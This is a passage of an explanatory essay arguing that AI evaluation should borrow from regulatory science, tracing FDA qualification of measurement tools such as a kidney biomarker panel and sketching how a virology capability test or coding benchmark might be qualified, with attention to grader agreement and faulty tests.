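# Regulatory science as a model for building AI measurement and evaluation capacity

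## What is regulatory science, and why is it proposed as a model for AI?

Regulatory science is the study of how to judge a product, including which test to run, how far to trust the result and what to compare it with. The best-known definition comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees food, drugs, medical devices, cosmetics and tobacco. The FDA's *Focus Areas of Regulatory Science* describes it as "the science of developing new tools, standards, and approaches" for assessing the safety, efficacy, quality and performance of some of the products the agency regulates. Both the agency and the companies it oversees use these tools, which include laboratory assays, animal models, methods of data analysis and reference materials. According to the FDA, industry concentrates on developing products and universities on the underlying science. A better toxicity test is neither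 a product nor a discovery, so neither group concentrates on it, although everyone needs it.

Several researchers, and now the US government, argue that AI needs a comparable science of measurement. Their argument concerns the quality of tests for AI systems. Whether an AI system should need a licence before release, as a drug does, is a separate question.

### Where the idea came from

The term "regulatory science" seems to date from the early 1970s, though the evidence is thin. *Introduction to Regulatory Science* (Steen, Moghissi and colleagues, 2024) traces it to an internal memorandum at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which one of the book's contributors wrote shortly after the agency opened in 1970. That contributor was probably Alan Moghissi, who joined the EPA at its founding. Colleagues objected that science is science, whatever its use, and a literature search in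 the early 1980s did not find the phrase. In *The Need for Regulatory Science Transparency at the EPA*, Moghissi (2011) told Congress that the phrase arose when new laws and court decisions set deadlines for many regulations, and the agency's scientists met them by taking short cuts and relying on judgement.

Others arrived at the term independently. In Japan, Mitsuru Uchiyama proposed a concept of regulatory science in 1987. *Regulatory science* (Kojima and Kasamatsu, 2015) describes it as reconciling technology with the needs of people and society. *You say regulatory science, I say mandated science* (Nerlich, 2014) lists several more attempts in the late 1980s, including Liora Salter's rival term "mandated science".

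The FDA took up regulatory science because new medicines were no longer arriving at the expected rate. Its 2004 report *Innovation or Stagnation*, usually known as the Critical Path report, observed that submissions of new drugs and biologics had slowed since 2000 while biomedical knowledge grew quickly. A compound entering its first human trials had about an 8 percent chance of reaching the market, down from a historical rate of about 14 percent. The FDA blamed the tests, since animal toxicology had changed little in decades and developers often had to judge new products with "the tools and concepts of the last century". The agency estimated that predicting failures 10 percent better before clinical trials began could save developers $100 million per drug.

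The figures show that success had become rarer. The FDA blamed this mainly on poor assessment tools, though a decline in the quality of the candidates would have produced much the same figures. But only the FDA could see how products fail across the whole industry, because companies keep the details of their failed programmes confidential. It wanted to turn that knowledge into publicly available tools.

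In August 2011, the FDA followed with a strategic plan, *Advancing Regulatory Science at FDA* (FDA, 2011), which named eight priority areas, including toxicology, manufacturing, food safety, and the evaluation of emerging technologies. The agency had long relied on some toxicology models and safety assays whose predictive accuracy was still uncertain. In the plan, it acknowledged that many such tests needed more rigorous validation against actual harm in people and animals.

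Regulatory science has no agreed definition. The Institute of Medicine's *Defining Regulatory Science* (2011) noted that no US regulator or standards-setting body had issued an official one, and Volpi, D'Agosto and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Science*, find that the term is still unsettled. They want it to mean the scientific study of regulation itself, including whether rules achieve their purpose. People who recommend regulatory science as a model for AI mean the FDA's narrower sense, the development of tools for assessment.

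### Science with a deadline

The FDA's definition leaves out the conditions under which people do this work. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, examined those conditions in *The Fifth Branch* (1990). Summarising the book in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, she describes regulatory science as a distinct domain that has to answer for both its facts and its norms, which helps explain why both scientists and politicians can attack it.

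Jasanoff (1993), in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, includes a table contrasting research science with regulatory science. Research scientists work mostly in universities, publish papers, answer to their peers and have no fixed deadline. If the evidence is unclear, they can wait for more. Regulatory scientists work in government and industry, often on unpublished studies, with statutory timetables and under political pressure. They answer to Congress, the courts and the media, and they usually have to accept or reject the evidence without waiting for more. Jasanoff adds that these are ideal types and that real science rarely fits either one.

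Two of Jasanoff's cases show what follows from this. The FDA asked an expert panel about sulfites, preservatives that had caused acute and sometimes fatal reactions in sensitive people. The panel's draft recommended warning labels, but after a public meeting with consumer groups, industry and scientists, it instead advised a ban for some foods, such as fresh produce on salad bars. The FDA agreed, and nobody seriously objected, although the evidence on the size of the risk was far from conclusive. For the sweetener aspartame, the agency tried something closer to a court, with three scientists as judges and others as witnesses. The judges were good at locating the disagreements, but when they concluded that the question of brain tumours needed more testing, the FDA overrode them and approved the sweetener for certain uses. Jasanoff infers that negotiation settles such disputes better than a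 contest does. A handful of short case histories is limited evidence for that inference, but they do make it plausible that good data alone will not settle a regulatory question.

Regulators need what Jasanoff calls "serviceable truth". In *Serviceable Truths* (2015), she uses the phrase to mean a shift from truth for its own sake towards the purpose a finding has to serve. In an interview that Nerlich quotes, she describes it as science that is "good enough for decisions". A team that has to finish testing an AI model before its launch date is in much the same position as the EPA's first scientists.

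### Three jobs that are easy to confuse

Before a regulator can judge a fever thermometer, somebody has to work out how to test it: at which temperatures, in what kind of bath, against which more accurate thermometer and with what margin of error. This is the science of assessment. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, then brings experts together to agree on and publish a procedure that every manufacturer can follow. Finally, the regulator decides whether a particular thermometer may go on sale.

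The FDA both does regulatory science and decides whether to approve products, which is one reason people confuse the two. A report on the FDA's own research distinguishes them. It calls the science a public good, and says that in each product decision the agency must judge independently and impartially whether the product meets the standard. The science can also be done by a body that doesn't approve products, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is the US national metrology institute, which maintains the country's measurement standards (metrology is the science of measurement and its application). Steen and colleagues point out that regulators often adopt the standards NIST creates. People who propose regulatory science as a model for AI want to copy the work of developing and testing measurement tools, and one can support that while holding any view about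 who should be allowed to sell AI products.

### The vocabulary of measurement

When a bathroom scale shows 70.4 kg, the measurand (the quantity the measurement is intended to measure) is the mass of the person standing on it. Even this definition needs some care, because clothes and breakfast can add a kilogram, and two people who disagree about a reading may have different measurands in mind.

If the person steps on and off ten times, the display may vary between 70.2 and 70.6 kg. That scatter reflects the scale's precision. Its resolution is the smallest change it can detect, here 0.1 kg at best. Measurement uncertainty accounts for both of these and any other source of doubt. It is a stated range of values that one can reasonably attribute to the quantity being measured, given the information used. A careful report of the reading might be 70.4 kg, give or take 0.5 kg. A drop of 0.2 kg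 over a week would then not be evidence that the person had lost weight.

Calibrating a bathroom scale means comparing it with something known. If it shows 20.3 kg with a 20 kg weight on it, it reads high at that point. The weight's maker checked it against a more accurate weight, which a calibration laboratory had checked against a still more accurate one, and the chain continues up to the standards of a national metrology institute. If someone has documented every link and its uncertainty, the scale's reading has metrological traceability. Each comparison adds some uncertainty, so the scale's reading is always less certain than the mass of the weight used to calibrate it. The known thing can also be a reference material, which is homogeneous and stable enough to calibrate or check measurements. For example, very pure gallium, which melts at 29.76 °C, is used to calibrate or check thermometers.

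Validation is evidence that a method is fit for a stated use. For example, a scale that is fit for following a diet may be unfit for calculating a baby's dose of medicine.

A measurement can be reliable without being valid. A scale is reliable if it gives the same figure every time, even if that figure is always off by 3 kg, an error that calibration can fix. But a perfectly calibrated scale is still not a valid test of health, because it measures only mass. For abstract concepts such as health, intelligence or safety, researchers use the term construct validity to mean the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure.

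### What an AI evaluation consists of

An AI evaluation has five parts: the model, the task set, the harness, the grader and the score. The model is one particular version with particular settings. The task set might be 500 faulty computer programs to repair. The harness is the software around the model during the test. It supplies the prompts and any tools and memory, limits the time or attempts, and runs the scoring. The grader, which may be a script, a human expert or another AI model, decides whether each answer is right. The score adds up the grader's verdicts, often as the percentage of tasks the model completed. In the analogy with the scale, the model is the thing being weighed, and the task set, harness and grader together make up the instrument. But the harness is also partly the thing being weighed, because a model with better tools can do more. Anyone who quotes a score for "the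 model" has decided, perhaps without noticing, whether to count the harness as part of it.

### The case for the comparison

In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) observe that a benchmark, a fixed dataset for comparing AI systems, is a measuring instrument. A metre stick can't show which of two sheets of paper is thicker, because the difference is too small for it to detect. They argue that AI researchers commonly make a similar mistake when they report that one system beats another on a benchmark without saying whether the benchmark can detect a difference of that size.

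Their worked example is WS353, a benchmark that had more than 1,500 citations. It tests whether a system can judge how similar two words are in meaning. Human raters scored 353 word pairs from 0 to 10, with 13 people rating the full set and 16 rating only 200 of the pairs. Researchers usually score an AI system by rank correlation, which measures how closely the system's ordering of the pairs matches the ordering by the raters' average scores. As a measuring instrument, WS353 has gaps. The dataset comes with no instructions on which metric to use. Intuition guided the choice of pairs and the rating scale, and nothing in the design corresponds to the physical effect that lets a thermocouple turn temperature into voltage. The order of the pairs may also matter, since a rater who has just considered "professor" and "botanist" may judge "professor" and "cucumber" differently. In metrology, changing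 the procedure creates a new instrument. Metrologists also treat the true value as unknowable, whereas AI researchers had come to treat human labels as the truth.

WS353 is a small, old example, and most of its problems come from human raters. Evaluations in which a model uses tools over many steps and a script checks the result have different problems. In both cases, anyone who reports a difference should know how small a difference the evaluation can detect.

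Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, argue from the history of drugs, cars and aircraft that tests must track performance in the real world, that measures need repeated refinement, and that somebody has to invest in the organisations that do the testing. Reports to a US database of vaccine side effects, for example, helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination and led to an adjusted dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. Their example of refinement is the thermometer. Early thermometers disagreed with one another, which showed how much they depended on a reliable liquid, and attempts to calibrate them deepened the understanding of temperature itself. The paper finds AI far behind in both real-world testing and refinement. By December 2023, fewer than 6 percent of evaluations of generative AI took account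 of how people interact with the system. Money is also short. Running HELM, a Stanford benchmark suite, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in commercial access fees and took 20,000 hours on specialised processors.

However, this history does not show that measurement alone caused the improvement, because good crash tests arrived together with a regulator able to act on them. Weidinger and colleagues cite an official estimate of 613,501 lives saved on American roads between 1960 and 2012, but they also report that Ralph Nader, who campaigned for the 1966 car safety law, credited much of the success to the enforcement of mandatory standards, including recalls of millions of vehicles and tyres.

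A more basic doubt is whether AI has properties that can be measured the way mass or temperature can. Weidinger and colleagues themselves note that developers design generative systems to be open-ended, which makes the measurement target hard to define, and that the same input can produce different outputs. Perrier (2025) complains in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that AI evaluation "has little in the way of metrology", and adds further obstacles. Well-established axioms describe how lengths add up, but nobody has such axioms for capability, fairness or alignment, which overlap and lack settled definitions. AI systems also change with further training, and competence in one setting may fail to carry over to another. Perrier concludes that metrology suits the hardware, while the behaviour of a model may call for psychometrics, the discipline that infers traits such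 as intelligence from answers to test items. This seems right as far as it goes, and it weakens the thermometer analogy without overturning it. Psychologists mostly lack physical reference standards like the kilogram, but they need reliability, validity and stated uncertainty as much as physicists do.

The US government has adopted the proposal in outline. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post for NIST's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), that America's AI Action Plan of 2025 charges NIST with leading "the development of the science of measuring and evaluating AI models". They concede that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone show that the measurement was valid. This concession is somewhat more credible because CAISI's job is to run such evaluations.

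Keller and colleagues' list of open questions shows how early the work is. Many concern validity. For example, a developer may claim that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark has only shown that it answers a certain set of problems correctly. Evaluators also do not know how well tests before release predict behaviour afterwards, how much of a benchmark was in a model's training data, or when they can trust one AI model to grade another. Other questions concern interpretation, because results appear without error bars or a human baseline, and there is no settled way to combine benchmarks that conflict. A last group concerns measurement in the field, such as whether AI helps people carry out realistic work in a biology laboratory. The list is not offered as complete, but it notably omits traceability and reference materials, which are staples of a metrology institute.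 NIST's scientists can usually take for granted what a weight measures and ask how accurately it does so, but for AI they must first establish what a test measures.

An AI score raises the same questions as a reading from the scale. The first is what the score is for and which decisions may rest on it, which the FDA settles for its own tools through a formal procedure called qualification. Another is whether anything, perhaps a frozen model or a fixed set of tasks, could serve the purpose of the 20 kg weight. A third is whether a second laboratory would get the same number. Rival companies all need such tools, but none of them can make much money by selling them, so it is unclear who would pay. Unlike the kilogram, an AI model may be replaced within months, so a method that takes years to validate could be ready only when nobody uses the model it was made for. And if cars became safer because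 a regulator could order recalls, good measurement may not develop until somebody has the power to require it.

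## How does the FDA qualify a measurement tool?

When the FDA qualifies a measurement tool, it examines the tool once, apart from any particular drug, and publicly concludes that developers can rely on it for a stated purpose. If a new laboratory test hasn't been qualified, a company that wants to use it in a drug trial can defend it in its own application to the FDA, but the next company has to make the same case again, usually without seeing the first company's data.

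The FDA started its biomarker programme in 2007 (Collins, Allen and colleagues, *Hurry Up and Wait*, 2025). Congress gave qualification a legal basis in the 21st Century Cures Act of 13 December 2016, which added section 507 to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. That section, *Qualification of drug development tools* (2016), lets anyone use a qualified tool for its qualified purpose, whoever produced the evidence. The FDA must publish the submissions, its decisions and summaries of its reviews, and it can withdraw a qualification if new information undermines it. Qualification does not change the standard of evidence for approving a drug, so a company using a qualified kidney test must still show that its drug is safe and effective.

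Qualification is voluntary. According to the FDA's guidance for applicants, *Qualification Process for Drug Development Tools* (2020), a company may use an unqualified tool if the FDA staff who review its drug agree. Their agreement does not qualify the tool for other companies to use.

### Eligible tools and the three submissions

Congress named two kinds of tool that the FDA can qualify, biomarkers and clinical outcome assessments, and let the agency add others. A biomarker is a measurable characteristic of the body, such as bone density or the amount of a protein in urine. A clinical outcome assessment measures how a patient feels or functions, often through a questionnaire. The FDA added animal models, but only for testing whether a drug works when researchers cannot ethically test that in people, as with treatments for anthrax. Animal models for ordinary safety testing are not eligible.

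An applicant makes three submissions. The letter of intent briefly describes the tool, the need for it, the proposed use and the scientific rationale. The qualification plan sets out the existing data, the gaps in them and the studies that would fill those gaps. The full qualification package contains the results, the study protocols, the code for the main statistical analyses and usually the data on each subject. The FDA aims to review the letter within 3 months, the plan within 6 and the full package within 10. A committee of FDA scientists and medical officers decides on each submission and must accept it before the applicant can make the next one.

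The targets add up to 19 months, but that total is a poor guide to how long qualification takes. The FDA starts counting only after it has checked that a submission is complete and understandable, and it sets no time limit for that check. The targets also exclude the time between submissions, when the applicant is running its studies.

### Why everything depends on the context of use

The FDA qualifies a tool only for a specific context of use, which states exactly what people may use the tool for, on what, and for which decision. A urine test might be reliable enough to prompt a second look at a group of volunteers but far too unreliable for deciding whether to stop treating one patient. The context of use determines how much evidence is enough because it determines what happens if the test is wrong.

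The original applicant can alter a qualified tool, for example by changing the markers in a panel, and re-enter the process at the second stage. Anyone who wants to change the context of use has to start again with a new letter of intent.

A context of use can be a single sentence, as in the FDA's *Qualification Decision and Executive Summary* for a "safety composite biomarker panel", a kidney test that combines a set of urine markers into one number. Researchers may use the panel "in conjunction with traditional measures" to help detect injury to the kidney's tubules. They may do so in phase 1 trials (the first trials of a drug in people) with healthy volunteers, when they already have reason to fear that the drug could injure human tubules. Each of these conditions limits the panel's use, and the panel's history shows why the FDA wanted them.

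### The kidney biomarkers, from rats to people

Some drugs injure the kidney's tubules, the fine tubes that recover most of what the body needs from the fluid the kidney filters out of the blood. Doctors usually check for this injury by measuring creatinine in the blood, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work badly. In *Clinical Review of PSTC/FNIH Kidney Safety Biomarker Qualification Submission*, Blank and Thompson (2016), both FDA medical reviewers, explain that creatinine reflects kidney function and is neither sensitive nor specific for injury. Researchers therefore try to keep doses in early trials well below those that damaged animals' kidneys, and may never reach a dose at which the drug works.

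Merck and Novartis identified new markers of kidney injury in urine, tested them, and shared the findings with the other members of a consortium of drug companies, as Technology Networks reports in *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results*. The consortium then applied to the American and European regulators. Drug companies had never before worked as a group to propose and qualify safety tests.

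In rats, the consortium could compare the markers with a good reference, histopathology. A pathologist examines the kidney tissue under a microscope after the rat has received a drug, so researchers know which animals were injured and where. The FDA's *BQRT Review of PSTC Nephrotoxicity Biomarkers* includes an analysis of receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves for different kinds of tissue damage. An ROC curve shows, for every possible cut-off, the share of injured animals a marker detects and the share of healthy ones it wrongly flags. The review also covers a harder test, whether a marker adds information to the two traditional blood tests, creatinine and urea nitrogen.

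The markers detect different kidney problems. *Evaluation of renal injury and function biomarkers* explains that KIM-1, a protein, indicates changes in the tubules, whereas β2-microglobulin indicates damage to the kidney's filters or poor recovery of proteins by the tubules. In later rat studies, another of the markers, clusterin, rose with tubular injury anywhere in the kidney and detected regenerating tubules in the kidney's outer layer better than all the traditional markers did.

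On 14 April 2008, the FDA sent the consortium its conclusions on seven biomarkers in rats in the letter *Review Submission of the Qualification of Seven Biomarkers of Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity* (FDA, 2008). The European Medicines Agency's committee adopted its own conclusions that month and, after a public consultation, issued them as *Final Conclusions on the Pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS Experience* (2009). Both agencies would consider results from the new tests in addition to those from the traditional ones.

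The urine tests' success in rats did not show that they would work in people. The National Academies' *Accelerating the Development of Biomarkers for Drug Safety* (2009) reports that only 40 to 60 percent of harmful effects in animal studies predict toxicity in human trials. Researchers also cannot dissect a healthy volunteer's kidney to check whether a urine test was right.

On 27 July 2015, the consortium and a second partnership, run by the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, submitted a different panel for use in people. It has six markers: clusterin, cystatin C, KIM-1, NAG, NGAL and osteopontin. Researchers first divide each marker's concentration by that of creatinine in the same urine sample, which corrects for how dilute the urine is. They then divide the result by the same person's value before the drug, which gives a fold change (FC). The composite measure (CM) is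 the geometric mean of the six fold changes:

CM = exp[(ln FC₁ + ln FC₂ + … + ln FC₆) / 6]

If all six markers double, the composite is 2. If one marker triples and the other five stay the same, the composite is only about 1.2, so a strong signal from one marker can almost disappear. This is presumably one reason the FDA also tells researchers to follow up a markedly high value in any single marker or person. Finally, researchers take the geometric mean of the composites for everyone who received a given dose and compare it with a threshold. The threshold depends on the group's size and on how often a group of healthy people would exceed it by chance.

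The thresholds came from a study at a single site, which enrolled 89 healthy volunteers, most of them white and overweight. Researchers took samples about 20 days apart, gave no drug, and had usable results from 76 people. The study shows how much the composite varies in healthy people, but it cannot show whether the composite detects injury. To test that, the applicants looked at 39 patients from a cancer trial. Thirteen had received the drug cisplatin and shown signs of kidney injury, 22 had received it without such signs, and 4 had undergone only surgery.

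Blank and Thompson report no substantial differences between these groups on the panel, and the patients as a whole were outside the healthy range even before treatment. But the comparison was weak because researchers had classed the patients by whether their creatinine rose, and creatinine was the test that the panel was supposed to improve on. Some of the supposedly uninjured patients may have had damage that creatinine missed. The trial also had a different purpose, and its staff had collected samples at irregular times. The result therefore doesn't show that the panel fails, but it leaves the panel's sensitivity and specificity for drug injury in people unknown, as Blank and Thompson acknowledged. They added that nobody had checked the thresholds on a second set of data and that blood in the urine interferes with some of the laboratory tests for the individual markers.

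The FDA qualified the panel anyway. BioCentury's *FDA grants first qualification of a clinical safety biomarker* (2018) reported the decision on 26 October 2018, more than three years after the submission and ten and a half years after the rat letter. The FDA reasoned that the evidence from animals and patients supported the individual markers, and that the risk to volunteers was minimal because researchers would run the standard tests too. It also saw a limited qualification as a starting point. The applicants wanted other companies to produce the missing data by using the panel.

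Blank and Thompson had proposed a more cautious claim than the applicants. In their view, a composite above the threshold means only that a group differs from healthy volunteers, which is a reason to investigate further. The final context of use refers to detecting tubular injury, which is closer to the applicants' request, but the FDA's conclusion in the same document follows Blank and Thompson's interpretation. Readers could therefore disagree about what the panel measures.

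Researchers cannot rely on this qualification to use the panel in patients or in later trials, or to replace creatinine with it. The FDA did not set a composite value that counts as injury. It also did not qualify the panel for monitoring an individual, which is what a doctor running a trial would most like to do. A follow-on project aims to qualify eight urine markers for monitoring individuals with normal kidney function. The FDA has accepted the project's qualification plan, according to Bioanalysis Zone's *FDA endorses urine biomarker panel for monitoring drug-related kidney injury risks*, and the partners intended to submit the full package next. In its *Qualification Plan Determination Letter* of 6 December 2024, the FDA was still asking whether the assays for the six newer markers were good enough for decisions about one person.

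### The separate programme for medical devices

The FDA's centre for medical devices runs a separate programme for medical device development tools, outside section 507. Like the section 507 programme, it qualifies biomarkers, outcome assessments and animal models for a context of use. The FDA's 2020 guidance on drug tools leaves the standards of evidence for both programmes to other documents, but one questionnaire went through both programmes with different results.

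The Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire asks people with heart failure about their symptoms, physical limits and quality of life. *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?* (Yang, Bousnina and colleagues, 2025) compares how the FDA's device and drug sides qualified it. The device centre qualified it as a primary endpoint (the main result by which a trial succeeds or fails) or a secondary one, including in pivotal trials, the large trials that support an application. The drug side took 4.3 years and in April 2020 qualified it only as a "measure" whose properties needed further work. A drug company that wants to use it as a primary endpoint must therefore provide further evidence that a device company need not.

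This large difference for a single questionnaire might mean that the device centre asks for less evidence, or that the two centres judge the same evidence differently. One case is not enough to tell which, but it does show that "qualified by the FDA" means little unless the reader knows which centre qualified the tool and for what use.

### The record

The FDA's programme for drug development tools has qualified few tools. *FDA Updates DDT Metrics* (Singh Deo, 2026) reports FDA figures showing that, as of 31 July 2026, 160 projects were in development and 22 tools had been qualified, five of them in the previous 12 months. The qualified tools are 11 biomarkers, 10 clinical outcome assessments and one animal model. ISTAND, a newer programme for innovative technologies, had 27 projects and had qualified no tools. Seven months earlier, the FDA (2026) had counted 151 projects and 20 qualified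 tools.

These totals are not a success rate, since many projects are still young and the count of projects in development excludes those that applicants abandoned. A better sign of trouble is that 141 of the 160 had not got past the letter of intent. By July 2025 the FDA had accepted 61 biomarker projects and qualified eight biomarkers, and Collins and colleagues found that seven of the eight predated the 2016 Act. The exception was the kidney panel of 2018, which the FDA reviewed under the earlier procedure. The FDA qualified no more biomarkers until November and December 2025, when it qualified three, according to AgencyIQ's *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers*. One of them was bone mineral density in osteoporosis, which the FDA accepted as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for a direct benefit such as fewer fractures.

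Two analyses of the FDA's public records compare its review times with its targets.

| Submission | FDA target | Biomarkers, median (Collins and colleagues) | Outcome assessments, mean (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | 3 months | 6 months | 3.6 months |
| Qualification plan | 6 months | 14 months | 8.4 months |
| Full qualification package | 10 months | No dates available | 12.5 months |

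The biomarker figures look much worse partly because the two teams measured review time from different dates. Collins and colleagues counted from the day the applicant sent the submission. Yang and colleagues counted from the day the FDA declared it reviewable, as the FDA's targets do, and measured the initial check separately. For qualification plans, that check took another 76 days on average. The numbers are also small, with only five full packages in the last row. Even counting from the later date, the FDA missed its target for nearly half of the submissions.

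The biomarker programme shows little sign of improvement. The median review took 13.4 months for the 12 letters of intent submitted after the FDA published its targets in November 2020, compared with 5.1 months for earlier letters. Reviews of qualification plans were somewhat faster after that date, at 11.9 months, but still took about twice as long as the target.

A qualified tool may still go unused. Yang and colleagues searched the FDA's approval documents for the seven outcome assessments that it had qualified by October 2024. Qualification had taken six years on average. Only three of the assessments had supported drug approvals, for 11 medicines in total, and none of those three had served as a primary endpoint. One, the heart failure questionnaire, had appeared on drug labels. But it had been in use since 2003, long before it was qualified, so the programme contributed little to this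 success.

The FDA qualified EXACT, a questionnaire about flare-ups of chronic lung disease, in 2014. But when a company later asked to use it as a secondary endpoint, the agency replied that it was better suited to exploratory use and that such questionnaires were generally unreliable in patients with moderate to severe disease. The labels of all three drugs whose makers used EXACT cite a different, unqualified questionnaire. The study covers only outcome assessments, so biomarkers may have fared better.

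### The criticism and the replies

Both teams conclude that the programme has had limited impact. Collins and colleagues work for Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that wants the programme reformed, and Yang and colleagues come from Howard University and the drug company Genentech. Drug companies would gain from quicker acceptance of new measures, but the figures come from public FDA records.

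The critics point out that companies can instead have a new biomarker accepted within a single drug application, which Collins and colleagues describe as the more common route. A company has reason to prefer this route because it needs an answer only for its own drug and can keep its data to itself. The fees that drug companies pay the FDA also fund the review of applications, whereas the biomarker programme has no such funding of its own. But other companies cannot easily build on a tool when one firm owns the evidence for it. Some reformers now want to improve this route. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review* (2026) looks for ways to reuse biomarker evidence in individual drug programmes, and treats reform of the formal qualification programme as a separate task.

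At a meeting in December 2025, FDA representatives blamed a shortage of staff, saying that reviews stall when experts from other parts of the agency are unavailable, according to *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives* in the trade publication Pink Sheet. Several outside groups at the meeting strongly supported the programme and asked for industry fees to help fund it. The current fee agreement expires in September 2027, and its successor is expected to strengthen the programme, according to Pink Sheet's *Tiered, Risk-Based Approach Could Increase US FDA Biomarker Qualification Utility*. The same article describes a working group's proposal for tiers of recognition, which could give a tool with partial evidence formal status before full qualification. The kidney panel already had something similar in its very narrow context of use.

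Nicholas King, who directs the consortium behind the rat biomarkers, told Bioanalysis Zone that new safety tests are adopted faster when competitors work together. The kidney case only partly supports him. By sharing data, companies got seven markers accepted by two regulators at once in 2008, but over the next ten years they did not produce a good human reference for tissue damage.

More reviewers would shorten only some of the delay. After the FDA accepted their letter of intent, applicants took a median of 32 months to prepare a qualification plan, or 47 months if the biomarker was a surrogate endpoint. Preparing the plan took more than twice as long as the FDA's review of it, and most of the studies it describes are done later.

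## What would qualifying an AI evaluation require?

Suppose a public body offered to qualify AI evaluations as the FDA qualifies biomarkers. The applicant, perhaps a non-profit that writes biology tests, would make the same three submissions: a letter of intent, a qualification plan and a full package. The full package would contain a record of every run instead of data on each subject, along with the grading code.

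The steps of the procedure carry over easily to AI tests, except for publication. The FDA must publish the submissions it receives, but if a reviewing body published an AI test's questions and answers, they could end up in the training data of the next models. Reviewers would have to see these in confidence and publish the rest. The harder part is the evidence, and the amount needed depends on the context of use, as it did with the kidney panel.

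### A sample context of use

A plausible candidate is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 written questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. SecureBio, a non-profit, developed it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, results of this kind have influenced AI companies' recent decisions to add safety measures, so the test already has a part in real decisions. A hypothetical context of use for such a test might read:

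> A developer may use the score, together with a review by virologists, to decide before release whether a language model needs extra safeguards against biological misuse. The developer must test the version it intends to release, with safety filters switched off and with the search and analysis tools that users will have. A score below the threshold supports the conclusion that the model would not substantially help people without laboratory training to carry out virology procedures. If the score is above the threshold, the developer must either add the safeguards or measure the help directly, although the score does not show that the model would help these people. Developers must not use the score to judge how much the model helps trained scientists. The developer must run the test again after further training or if users get new tools.

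Much of this wording specifies what the developer is testing. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates a system's "identity conditions", such as its name, version and any fine-tuning, from its operational context, which includes settings, tools and limits on computation. A score is hard to interpret without both. The filters are off because a refusal would count as a wrong answer, and the score would then understate what the model could tell someone who got around the filters.

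The wording also treats low and high scores differently, because the two mistakes have different consequences. A developer will release a dangerous model without protection if it scores too low, and will spend months building safeguards for a harmless model if it scores too high. Those safeguards will also block some legitimate scientific questions. A low score is also easier to interpret, because a model that cannot answer a virologist's questions probably cannot guide a beginner through the work, while a model that can answer them may or may not be able to.

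For some years, developers relied on low scores. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a member of the team behind a laboratory trial described below writes that companies could help rule out risks by pointing to biology tests on which their models did worse than experts. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Since then, leading models have been above the expert threshold, where a score is least useful for judging risk.

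Official guidance has begun to include something similar. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST, in a draft on automated benchmarks, tells evaluators to specify both the intended use of a measurement and the capability it is supposed to measure. This covers the first half of a context of use but leaves out the regulator's conclusion that the test is good enough for that use.

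### Correct questions and consistent grading

A reviewer would first check that the questions have right answers and that the grader accepts them. SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used tests of programming ability, failed this check. It consists of 500 problems from real software projects. The model writes a fix, and automated tests determine whether the fix works. OpenAI prepared the benchmark in 2024 by having software developers screen an older collection for unclear problems and unfair tests.

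In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of those 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

Faulty tests are most likely among the problems that models fail, so the 59.4 percent figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other problems are sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16 percent, are faulty. An audit of failures is also likely to miss tests that accept wrong fixes, because models would appear to do well on those problems. OpenAI had a reason to find faults, since it sells coding models that look worse when a benchmark rejects correct work, but it also had a reason not to, since it had helped to make the dataset.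 A qualifying body would want an auditor with neither interest and a sample drawn partly at random.

About three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on the portions of the virology test they took, according to Hindustan Times. The low score could mean that the questions are very hard or that some of the official answers are wrong. Other virologists would have to check the answers independently to find out which.

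Where grading takes judgement, reviewers would also want to know how far graders agree beyond what chance would produce. One common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. Suppose two graders each pass 90 percent of answers. If each chose which answers to pass at random, they would still agree on 82 percent of them. If they actually agree on 90 percent, alpha is only 1 − 0.10/0.18, or about 0.44.

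*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes a minimum alpha of 0.80 for any score that decides whether a company may deploy a system. This is not an established standard, but a qualifying body would need some threshold of this kind. It could not apply one to 26 of the 55 papers on AI agent evaluations that Caban surveyed, because they did not report any statistic that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers by hand to cover the main kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the field.

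Graders can agree and still be wrong. Caban cites a review of ten agent benchmarks in which an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the tasks in an airline-booking test. Two graders applying the same rules would have agreed perfectly about those passes. He also argues that errors multiply from one stage to the next. If a test keeps 70 percent of the valid signal when its makers write the tasks, 80 percent when software simulates the users and 75 percent in the grading, it retains 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42 percent. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb. In the five benchmark set-ups he examined, he found that the losses in the first two stages could be measured but the loss in grading could not. The rule still explains why a reviewer could not accept good evidence about the grader in place of evidence about the tasks.

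Finally, a qualifying body would ask for repeated runs of the same model, with the questions reordered and reworded, to find out how much the score varies.

### Measuring the right thing

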